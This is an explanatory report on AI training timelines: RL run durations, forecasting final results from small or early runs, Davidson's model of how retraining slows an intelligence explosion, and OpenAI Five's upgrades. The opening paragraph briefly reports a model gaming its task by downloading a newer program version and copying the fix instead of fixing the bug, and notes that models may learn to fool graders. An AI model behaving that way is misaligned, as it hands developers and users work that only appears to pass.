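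These graders judged finished rollouts, so they could reduce the number of updates needed but not the wait for each one. If a grader could reliably judge half-finished work, the training program could update the model before the task ended. But the model could learn to produce work that the grader wrongly scored highly. Xiaomi had this problem even with tests on finished work. When asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program, its model sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the fix.

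After the main RL run, Xiaomi also used a method that avoids repeating whole tasks. The model started from different points in recorded rollouts and wrote only the next turn, while a specialised teacher model assessed each token. A recorded task with 100 turns provides 100 short exercises, which the model can do in parallel. The developer must already have a good teacher, so the method works better for passing on a skill than for discovering one.

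The most drastic shortcut is to train only on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to long ones. Some skills probably would carry over, such as writing correct code or reading error messages. But a model that never works for more than ten minutes gets no practice at noticing, hours later, that an early decision was a mistake.

Xiaomi found a different kind of transfer when it trained a model to program with four sets of tools and tested it with three others. The average score with the unfamiliar tools rose from about 50% to 66%. This suggests that RL can teach skills useful beyond the training conditions, but it is not evidence about longer tasks.

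### How early a run reveals its outcome

Researchers can test an idea faster if they can stop a run early and predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues studied this using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, mostly on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 updates, they measured how often the model solved 1,000 problems held out from training.

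The researchers first compared individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to check that each still helped. Finally, they tested the recipe in runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. On the 80 chips of their standard set-up, these runs would take about 2 days, 8 days and up to 52 days respectively.

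To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the share the model would approach with unlimited compute. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is. The fits usually exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rose quickly and less regularly.

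The forecasts were accurate for stable recipes. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, with a predicted ceiling of 0.645, closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the estimated ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the paper treats differences under 0.02 as noise.

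The forecast depended heavily on the choice of formula. When fitted to the same first half of the largest run, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

These forecasts extend to two to three times the compute used to make them. If the largest run took 52 days, the researchers would have to wait 26 days for the forecast. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar range when it tested this formula and a simpler one. Both were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable for coding and planning. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 extended to at least a thousand times the compute used to make them.

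In several of these experiments, the method that led early ended up with a lower ceiling. A short run may therefore mislead researchers even if they need only a ranking of two methods rather than an exact forecast. The table gives the fitted values for four versions of ScaleRL. The last column, calculated from the curves, shows the share of its eventual gain that each version had made after 4,000 GPU-hours, the length of the initial tests.

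| Version | Compute for half the gain (GPU-hours) | Ceiling | Share of gain after 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14,000 tokens per answer | 2,542 | 0.610 | 70% |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer | 11,272 | 0.645 | 12% |
| 512 rollouts per update | 2,818 | 0.605 | 65% |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 10,909 | 0.645 | 15% |

A researcher who stopped after two days and picked the higher score would have chosen short answers and small batches, both wrong for a long run. Fitting a curve helps only if the run has gone far enough to show where it is heading. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the two slower versions had made less than a sixth of their eventual gain. With small batches, scores on separate benchmarks also stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising, a drawback that the curves did not show.

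Short runs can also miss instability that appears later. The researchers' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's did so after 6,000. A curve fitted to the stable part of a run would not predict this, although a growing share of cut-off answers often gave some warning.

The benefit of a change could also depend on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the initial tests, but made little difference once the other improvements were in place. It helped again in training Llama 4 Scout. A lab that had tested the change only on the small model with the full recipe might have dropped it.

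Khatri and colleagues left tasks with many turns to future research. Their model answered each problem in a single turn, so a run could include thousands of updates. On 80 chips, each of the 7,400 updates in the largest run would have taken about ten minutes. With eight-hour rollouts and a staleness limit of eight, the same number of updates would take at least 308 days, and a forecast based on the first half of the run would take five months.

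### How long RL runs take

Small RL experiments take days. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that training models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four H200 chips took 60 to 72 hours per run.

Among larger models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, according to Khatri and colleagues, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The RL would have taken about two days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for pretraining, if it could have used them all fully.

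Xiaomi puts the cost of RL at $2.6 million for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, using thousands of chips in a single run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $2.6 million would buy 1.3 million GPU-hours, which is 27 days on 2,000 chips or 11 days on 5,000. Part of the elapsed time was spent recovering from failures, including faulty chip memory, a grader that could not be reached over the network, and rollouts too long to fit in memory.

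Other developers have reorganised RL in ways that could save time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, and then training one model to imitate them all. The experts do not depend on one another, so a laboratory with enough chips could train them at the same time. Training would then take as long as the slowest expert plus the final imitation step, rather than the combined time for all the experts plus that step. The Chinese company Z.ai adopted asynchronous RL for long tasks in *GLM-5* (2026).

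Much less is public about the leading closed models. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, its first model to rely heavily on RL for reasoning. Epoch AI considers the public data on compute used after pretraining too sparse to estimate a trend. The main evidence on how long these runs take therefore comes from open models, which may be a poor guide to the largest runs.

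The published cases support the view that RL can deliver a better model sooner than a new pretraining run can, but this advantage may shrink. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3. Adding chips can keep much of an increase in compute from lengthening a run, but it cannot shorten a task whose steps must happen in sequence. The next table applies the formula for asynchronous training, with a staleness limit of four, to tasks of different lengths.

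| Longest rollout | Minimum for 30 updates | Minimum for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.5 hours | 10 days |
| 8 hours | 2.5 days | 83 days |
| 1 week | 53 days | 4.8 years |

With hour-long tasks, even 1,000 updates could take much less time than a pretraining run. With week-long tasks, RL would be practical only if a few dozen updates were enough, if training still worked with rollouts from much older versions of the model, or if the model could learn most of what it needed from shorter tasks.

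## Davidson's calculation: how far retraining slows accelerating progress

Retraining delays the benefit of better methods, whichever stage of training takes longest. Davidson estimated how much this delay would matter in a software intelligence explosion. His research note, published by Forethought in March 2025, contains a short theoretical argument and two spreadsheet models, and he describes it as rough. The theoretical argument implies that retraining makes the acceleration take about 20% longer. In the spreadsheet models, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long.

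### From five doublings to six

Davidson starts from a standard economic model of research, in which AI systems do all the work. Each improvement makes them more productive but also makes the next improvement harder to find. If the gain in productivity outweighs the growing difficulty, progress speeds up. Davidson measures progress in doublings of software, each of which halves the training compute needed for a given capability. His median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

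So far, the model assumes that better software takes effect at once. Davidson then adds retraining, so each round of progress involves finding better methods and then training a new model with them. To complete a round in half the time, a laboratory has to halve the time for both steps. It needs five doublings of software to halve the time spent finding methods, and one more to halve the training time by training an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five.

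The effect on the timetable follows from the growth equation. Let *S* be the level of software, starting at 1, and *g* its initial growth rate. If the pace doubles every *N* doublings, then

d*S*/d*t* = *g* × *S*^(1 + 1/*N*),

and *S* reaches infinity after a time *N*/*g*. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Davidson expects real software to reach some other limit first, but the date is a convenient measure of how fast the model accelerates. Retraining replaces *N* with *N* + 1. If software doubles every month at its initial pace, the equation gives these results:

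| Doublings before the pace doubles | With retraining | Months to infinity | With retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 100% |

Retraining adds about a month and a half in every row. This is a small delay for an explosion that lasts over a year, but it doubles the length of one that would otherwise last six weeks.

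Newer estimates of *N* are lower than Davidson's. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use central estimates from the supplementary materials of Chan and colleagues, under which the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. Retraining would raise this to 3.6, so the acceleration would take 39% longer. If software initially doubles every 4.5 months, as Li and colleagues assume, the singularity would arrive after about 23 months instead of 16.7. They use these values only as an illustration, but the lower *N* is, the less well Davidson's 20% works as a general estimate.

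### The spreadsheet models

The spreadsheets start on the day a laboratory finishes the first AI system that can do all of AI research. Training it took 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP, about 2,600 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. At that point, software doubles roughly every month, which Davidson estimates is about ten times the pace of 2025.

In the version with retraining, the laboratory uses half the chips from that run to search for better methods and the other half to keep training the model. Better methods make each new training operation worth more, but they don't raise the value of the 10²⁹ operations already used to train the model, so progress is slow at first. The model's total effective training reaches 1.6 times its initial value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. Growth speeds up because the AI researchers' productivity rises in step with this total,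 so they find better methods faster.

In the version without retraining, every new method improves the AI researchers immediately. Davidson starts both versions at the same research speed, so the difference between their results comes from the delay. The next table shows the number of months until software reaches infinity. The fourth column applies the short argument, with *N* + 1 in place of *N*, to the results without retraining.

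| Doublings before the pace doubles | Initial doubling time (months) | No retraining | Short argument | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 4.5 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

(The rows differ in the initial doubling time as well as in *N*, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.)

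If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. Davidson concludes that it is then unlikely to finish within ten months unless the parameters are extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long, and he considers it much more plausible that it finishes within ten months.

### Why the two methods disagree

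The short argument assumes laboratories shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, beginning well before AI systems do all the research. If run lengths fall in proportion, a 100-day run shrinks to about 10 days by the time software is improving ten times as fast. The spreadsheets assume none of this shortening has happened, or only some of it in the 30-day case. The last three columns of the table can therefore be read roughly as results for initial runs of 10, 30 and 100 days.

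The more realistic starting point depends on how suddenly full automation arrives. A gradual speed-up would give laboratories time and reason to shorten their runs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), a revision of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, predicts smaller speed-ups before AI systems fully automate coding than the earlier model did. If that is right, laboratories will have less reason to shorten their runs in advance, and the spreadsheets' starting point is more realistic.

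The historical trend is also some evidence against the short argument. If the trend in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* continued, frontier runs would last a year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. If automation came while runs were still getting longer, the first run could well exceed Davidson's 100 days. But a lab whose research had suddenly become ten times as fast could choose a different length for its next run.

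### A shorter run or a stronger model

A laboratory can use gains in efficiency to shorten its training runs, as Eth and Davidson suggest, or to train stronger models. Cutting a run from 100 days to 10 on the same chips reduces its effective compute by a factor of ten. Faster software progress makes up this loss sooner. Recovering it takes about two years if software progress triples the value of compute every year, but a little over three months if it doubles that value every month.

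Davidson notes that frontier models come out one to two years apart. Suppose a round of progress takes 12 months, 9 for research and 3 for training, and research time halves after five doublings of software efficiency go into making better models. The laboratory can use all its efficiency gains to make better models and keep its training runs at three months, or it can use one doubling in every six to shorten the runs, as in the short argument.

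| Doublings of software so far | Length of a round with three-month runs | Length of a round with shortened runs | Effective compute given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | none |
| 5 | 7.5 months | 6.7 months | factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | factor of 3.2 |
| 15 | 4.1 months | 2.1 months | factor of 5.7 |
| 20 | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | factor of 10 |

After five doublings, shortening the training runs makes little difference, because training took up only a quarter of the round at the start. After twenty doublings, software has improved a million-fold, and shortening the runs makes each round three times as fast, though the laboratory gives up a factor of ten of that improvement to shorten them. If the laboratory never shortened its runs, every round would take at least three months.

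Sevilla and colleagues' formula gives a similar answer: if software doubles every month, the best length for a training run is about six weeks. If the model will also do research, a shorter run has a further benefit that the formula leaves out, because a better researcher starts work sooner. So a laboratory might have a 100-day run in progress on the first day of full automation, but it would have little technical reason to plan another.

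But a company competing for customers may want the strongest AI system it can sell, even if a weaker one would have been ready in time to speed up its research. None of Davidson's models includes customers or rivals.

### Does half the compute mean half the time?

The short argument works only if halving the compute for training also halves the training time. Whether it does depends on how the new method saves compute. If the model learns as much from half the text, training needs half as many updates of the same size and takes half as long on the same chips. But if a smaller model becomes as good as a larger one, the number of updates may stay the same. The laboratory then has to make each update twice as fast by spreading less work over the same number of chips, and limits on parallel training eventually prevent this. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow the explosion much more if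 laboratories cannot parallelise enough.

Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cautious assumptions, H100 chips would already be losing efficiency in Davidson's starting case of 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, though the true limit could be much higher. Using less compute also does little to shorten reinforcement learning on long tasks.

The short argument also assumes that research stops while the new model trains, but Davidson points out that researchers keep working. In the 12-month example, a laboratory that overlapped the two steps could release a model every nine months, though each model would use methods at least three months old at release. Overlap therefore makes the slowdown smaller than the short argument implies. The spreadsheets already account for this overlap, since half the chips are used for research while the other half train models.

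That even split is another assumption. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies spend most of their research and development compute on producing data and on internal research rather than on final training runs. Davidson's split is not quite comparable, because it covers only the chips that trained the first system. Still, this spending pattern suggests that a laboratory might give retraining less than half of those chips. New methods would then arrive sooner but take longer to reach the model, so overall progress could be faster or slower.

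New AI systems may also need new data, which none of Davidson's models includes. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion, because AI systems need data to master research. Davidson told Transformer that he expects the market to overcome such shortages.

### Improvements that need no retraining

Davidson's calculation with retraining leaves out improvements that a laboratory can apply to a finished AI model. His examples include better prompts, better tools and quantization, which reduces the computing resources a model needs by storing its parameters with less precision. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, might also count. He thinks that large enough gains of this kind could allow a very fast explosion without training from scratch.

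The results with and without retraining are therefore the two ends of a range. In the row where the pace doubles after three doublings, the explosion takes 5 months if every improvement takes effect at once, and 16 months if every improvement has to go through training and the first run lasted 100 days. A real laboratory would have improvements of both kinds, so its time would fall between the two.

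How close the intelligence explosion gets to the fast end depends on how far the quick improvements go before they run out. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects such gains to run out quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. If he is right, quick improvements would make the explosion start faster, but retraining would still limit its speed for most of its duration.

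### Upgrading against starting again: OpenAI Five

Davidson's spreadsheet optimistically assumes that the laboratory keeps improving the same model and never throws away earlier training. But some discoveries, such as a new architecture, may not fit into an existing model. Davidson mentions a version by Ege Erdil in which the laboratory must train each new model from scratch, but doesn't report its results.

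Starting again would set a laboratory back most at the beginning, when the existing model took 100 days to train and methods have barely improved. Once training is ten times as efficient, the laboratory could match the original model with a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to 20 days on half of the original chips.

OpenAI once tried both approaches on the same problem. In 2018 and 2019, it trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers kept one model in training for ten months while they changed its network, its training program and the version of the game. About every two weeks, they performed what they called surgery. Where possible, they built a new network that made the same decisions as the old one, even if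 it was larger or received more information, and continued training. They did this more than twenty times, and some other attempts failed. Eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, they moved it to a new version of the game, which would have been impossible if they had needed to start again.

Afterwards the developers trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch with the final methods and the final version of the game.

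| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | upgraded over twenty times | trained once, from scratch |
| Elapsed time | 10 months, including 180 days of training | 2 months |
| Compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | 770 | 150 |
| Result | beat the world champions | won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaFLOP/s-day is the computation done by running 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Berner and colleagues calculate that the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10 if they had retrained for two months after each of twenty major changes. They concede that in practice they would have made fewer changes.

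The paper dates Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is less than four weeks, not two months. The compute figures fit two months better. OpenAI Five averaged 4.3 petaFLOP/s over its 180 days of training, using between one and about three times as much hardware as Rerun. Rerun would have averaged 2.5 petaFLOP/s over two months but 6 over 25 days, which is more than OpenAI Five averaged with at least as much hardware. Even at 25 days each, twenty retrainings would have taken over 16 months.

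Surgery saved time, but the upgraded model levelled off at a lower skill than the fresh model, Rerun, which was still improving when the developers stopped it. In the spreadsheet, by contrast, each operation used to train an old model adds as much as one used to train a new model. However, Rerun's success depended on methods that the developers had worked out while upgrading OpenAI Five. An automated laboratory might similarly upgrade an existing model while its methods are changing quickly, then train a new one once enough improvements have built up.

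OpenAI Five is only one case. It used about 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a millionth as much as the first system in Davidson's spreadsheet, and its network was of a different type from today's language models. It shows that continual upgrading can work through many changes, but not how large the penalty would be for a modern model.

The experiments also give a rough idea of how much extra hardware speeds up training. In tests on early training, a model trained with a batch eight times as large, on about eight times as many machines, reached the same skill about 2.5 times as fast, so the total compute roughly tripled. On this basis, Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun would have taken five months with the smaller batch. They suspect that larger batches help more later in training, when the problem is harder.

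### If training time has a floor

Davidson's claim that retraining won't stop the acceleration assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. Ord examines what happens if they can't. He calls the time one round of the feedback loop takes the generation time, and shows that the level of software can become infinite by a given date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a lower limit above zero, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so the level of software stays finite.

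Suppose the first round takes 100 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then take 1,000 days in total. If no round can take less than 10 days, the first 22 rounds are unaffected and still take about 900 days. In the remaining 100 days, the laboratory completes about ten more rounds instead of infinitely many.

Ord thinks there is very likely a lower limit on the length of each round, and he expects the kind of shortening that Eth and Davidson describe to stop eventually. Progress could still be extremely fast. If each round multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would speed up while the rounds got shorter, then become exponential at the higher rate once their length stopped changing.

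Growth could even keep accelerating if each round brought a larger gain than the last. Li and colleagues study a version of the standard model in which every improvement takes effect after a fixed delay *D*. No singularity occurs, however short the delay, but in the long run the logarithm of software quality is multiplied by *r* in every period of length *D*. If *r* is 1.386, their illustrative value, and the delay is three months, the total number of software doublings would itself double about every six months.

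In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the retraining delay also becomes limiting as research gets faster, although difficulties coordinating or parallelizing research may become limiting first. The months-long explosions in Davidson's tables depend on how short a training round can get. A laboratory could complete 36 ten-day rounds a year, compared with at most about one round a year at the intervals he gives for today's frontier models.

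## GPT-4: forecasting one large run from small ones

Researchers do not have to wait for a large run if they can predict its result from small ones. This is easiest when all the runs use the same architecture, data and training method, and differ only in size. The best-known example is GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI forecast its final loss from runs that each used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

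### What OpenAI forecast

A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the developers therefore wanted a training method that behaved predictably at every size. They trained a series of smaller models with the same method and fitted the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *L* is the final loss and *C* is the training compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because no model can predict every next word.

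OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used none of that run's partial results. The report calls the forecast highly accurate, and a chart shows GPT-4 very close to the fitted curve, but the text gives no figure for the error.

Runs this small can save a great deal of time. If a large run occupies a whole cluster for 90 days, a run using a ten-thousandth of the compute takes about 22 hours on a hundredth of the chips.

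OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that pass the tests. The developers took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the results over a group of problems, and found that

−(average log pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*),

with *α* and *k* both positive. They recorded their forecasts before training finished. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

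The average log pass rate differs from the average pass rate, which is the score benchmarks usually report, and a forecast of one does not determine the other. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass rate of 50%, and so does a model that solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, but their average log pass rates are −0.69 and −1.20.

The method also works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, since a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. That rules out problems only a large model can solve, which are often the ones developers most want to know about. Some trends also change direction. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

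### Fitting and extending a curve

As an invented example, suppose three runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.50, 2.90 and 2.48. A researcher wants to forecast the loss of a run with 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times the largest of the three.

The loss falls by 0.60 and then by 0.42. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the first term of the formula by the same number, 10^*b*, so successive falls shrink by that number too. Here 10^*b* = 0.42/0.60 = 0.7, which makes *b* about −0.155. The first fall is 30% of *a*, so *a* = 0.60/0.3 = 2, and *c* = 3.50 − 2 = 1.50. The large run is six tenfold steps above the smallest one, so its forecast loss is

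2 × 0.7⁶ + 1.50 = 1.74.

A researcher who fit a power law without the irreducible loss to the last two runs would forecast a loss of 1.33, which is lower than the loss could ever go. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found the same problem with Pythia, a family of open models. Without an irreducible term, the formula underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50. Adding the term cut the average forecasting error from 22% to 6% on one version of the models and from 22% to 10% on another.

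But the irreducible loss is hard to estimate because the losses of small runs are far above it. The next table shows the example with the third loss changed by 0.02 in either direction, which is less than 1%.

| Measured loss of the third run | Estimated irreducible loss | Forecast for the large run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.46 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 2.48 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| 2.50 | 1.70 | 1.86 |

The error grows from under 1% to 7 or 8%. The problem persists with many more than three runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted several separate scaling laws, each to 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. The usual confidence intervals understate this uncertainty. In a simulation, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found them too narrow for forecasts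 far beyond the data.

An error in the exponent also distorts the forecast more the further it extends, even if the researcher knows the irreducible loss exactly. If the exponent is off by *δ*, then after *n* tenfold increases in compute, the forecast for the rest of the loss is off by a factor of 10^(*δn*).

| Error in the exponent | After 10 times the compute | After 100 times | After 10,000 times |
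|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 26% | 58% |

In the example, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the forecast by only about 0.02, because most of the remaining loss is irreducible. But the curve is so flat by then that lowering the loss by 0.02 would take about 1.8 times as much compute. A forecast can therefore be within 1 or 2% of the true loss and still be too imprecise to show whether a change to the recipe nearly doubled its efficiency.

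### Keeping the runs comparable

The example also assumes that the large run lies on the same curve as the small ones, which may be false if some setting suits small models but not large ones. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, causes the most trouble. Its best value often falls as models grow, and searching for it again at full size would take too much compute.

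Greg Yang and colleagues developed a remedy called muTransfer. Each unit in a neural network multiplies the signals from *n* other units by separate parameters and adds up the results. Common training methods, such as Adam, change every parameter by roughly the learning rate, however large *n* is. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one update shifts the unit's output by about *n* times the learning rate. Doubling the network's width at the same learning rate roughly doubles this shift, and training may become unstable.

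With muTransfer, the developer divides the learning rate of these parameters by the width of the network, and adjusts the starting values and the output layer to match. An update then has about the same effect at any width. A developer who finds the best learning rate at width 256 would use a sixteenth of it at width 4,096. The basic rule covers only width, so developers need further corrections for longer training.

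Other researchers fit a scaling law to the best learning rate. Lourie and colleagues note that many such methods work reasonably well, and suspect this is because large models are less sensitive to their settings. When they tried settings at random, 7.9% came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Some large runs fail in ways that a curve fitted to small runs cannot predict. The loss falls smoothly for weeks, then jumps and may not recover. Wortsman and colleagues (2023) reproduced some of these instabilities in small models by training them at unusually high learning rates. One instability starts in attention, the part of the model that determines how much each token draws on the others. The model scores pairs of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. If the scores grow too large, almost all the weight goes to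 a single token and training can break down. QK-norm prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys before multiplying them. It also works in the small models, so researchers can test such remedies without a large run.

Marin, an open project that documents its training runs in public, ran into this instability when it trained a model with 32 billion parameters. Its recipe had been stable in a model with 8 billion parameters and in a trial run with 70 billion, but this time the loss spiked much more often, and after about 80,000 updates the spikes became unmanageable. Limiting the size of updates, skipping bad ones and switching to another training method did not solve the problem. The team then added QK-norm and continued from the saved model. The spikes disappeared, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

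The team had considered QK-norm but left it out because earlier runs had gone well without it. A small model at a high learning rate might have exposed the weakness, though Marin does not mention trying one. The 70-billion-parameter trial was stable, so size was not the only cause.

### A forecast published before the run

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's forecast in advance, and the company did not publish the compute or the size of its models. Marin later made a similar forecast in public. *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained with a single recipe, with compute ranging from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. Marin registered its forecast before that run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run.

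The recipe includes QK-norm and a muTransfer-style rule for transferring the learning rate. The rule also corrects for training length by multiplying the learning rate by (*T*₀/*T*)^0.3, where *T* is the number of training tokens and *T*₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest model, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of its uncorrected value.

An error of 0.2% is small enough to be useful: in the invented example, it corresponds to a difference of about 10% in compute, compared with 80% for the error in the exponent. But Marin extrapolated by a factor of 300, not 10,000, and its largest run used only about 1/380 of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The result is therefore good evidence that careful forecasts work at moderate scale, but weaker evidence that they work for frontier models.

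Marin made another forecast for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the predicted loss as 2.252. According to a summary published with the announcement, the run beat the forecast, so the predicted loss was too high, but the summary does not give the final loss.

As in reinforcement learning, researchers can forecast the result from the early part of the run itself. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), they can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether a language model could make such a forecast earlier. Given the first 20% of one of Marin's small runs and a description of its set-up, the language model forecast eight later values of the loss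 with an average error of 0.045. With the loss curve alone, its average error was 0.58. The run trained a model with a single layer, so this is weak evidence about large models. Even if forecasts of this kind were perfect, researchers would still have to wait for the first fifth of the run, whereas OpenAI needed no results from the large run.

### The wrong balance between model size and text

Two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4, its researchers used small runs to work out how developers should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, recommended putting most of the increase into the model. Its formulas implied that, for compute *C*, the best model size grows roughly as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of text roughly as *C*^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind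 concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly *C*^0.5.

The difference is modest over a small range but huge over four orders of magnitude.

| Advice for 10,000 times the compute | Model size | Amount of text | Text per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 830 times | 12 times | falls to 1/69 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 100 times | 100 times | unchanged |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. They trained Chinchilla on about four times as much text, and it clearly outperformed Gopher. Other developers had also followed the 2020 advice, and Lourie and colleagues write that early language models were undertrained as a result.

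Later research traced the discrepancy to details that mattered most in the smallest models. Lourie and colleagues cite three causes that Porian and colleagues identified in 2024.

One was how researchers counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and some researchers leave these out of the count. By a common rule, a model with *l* layers of width *d* has about 12*ld*² other parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, embeddings make up about half the total in a model with 8 layers of width 512, but less than half a percent in one with 96 layers of width 12,288. Leaving them out roughly halves the small model's apparent size and barely changes the large one's, which alters the slope of the fitted line.

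Another was the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. A warm-up with a fixed number of updates can take up much of a short run but little of a long one, which makes short runs look worse than they should. The third was that researchers had not adjusted other settings to the size of the model.

Lourie and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checking them on models with up to 268 million. Different ways of counting parameters made little difference in their experiments. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the forecasting error by 98%, though a rough law was visible without it. The number of combinations of settings they tried at each model size mattered most. With 4 combinations they found no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate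 one reliably. A law emerged with 64, but it was not accurate until they tried 256.

Their sensitivity figures suggest why. If 7.9% of settings are good at 4 million parameters, a researcher who tries four at random has a 28% chance of finding at least one good setting. At 134 million parameters, where 28.1% are good, the chance is 73%. Poor searches therefore tend to make small models look worse than they are, which makes the fitted curve too steep.

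If Lourie and colleagues are right, the early scaling laws needed more careful small runs rather than larger ones, which supports the argument that better researchers could avoid some long runs. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip, and a laboratory can try hundreds of settings at the same time. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 of these small runs. However, their experiments stopped at 268 million parameters, and Lourie and colleagues advise against choosing between models by extrapolating losses very far.

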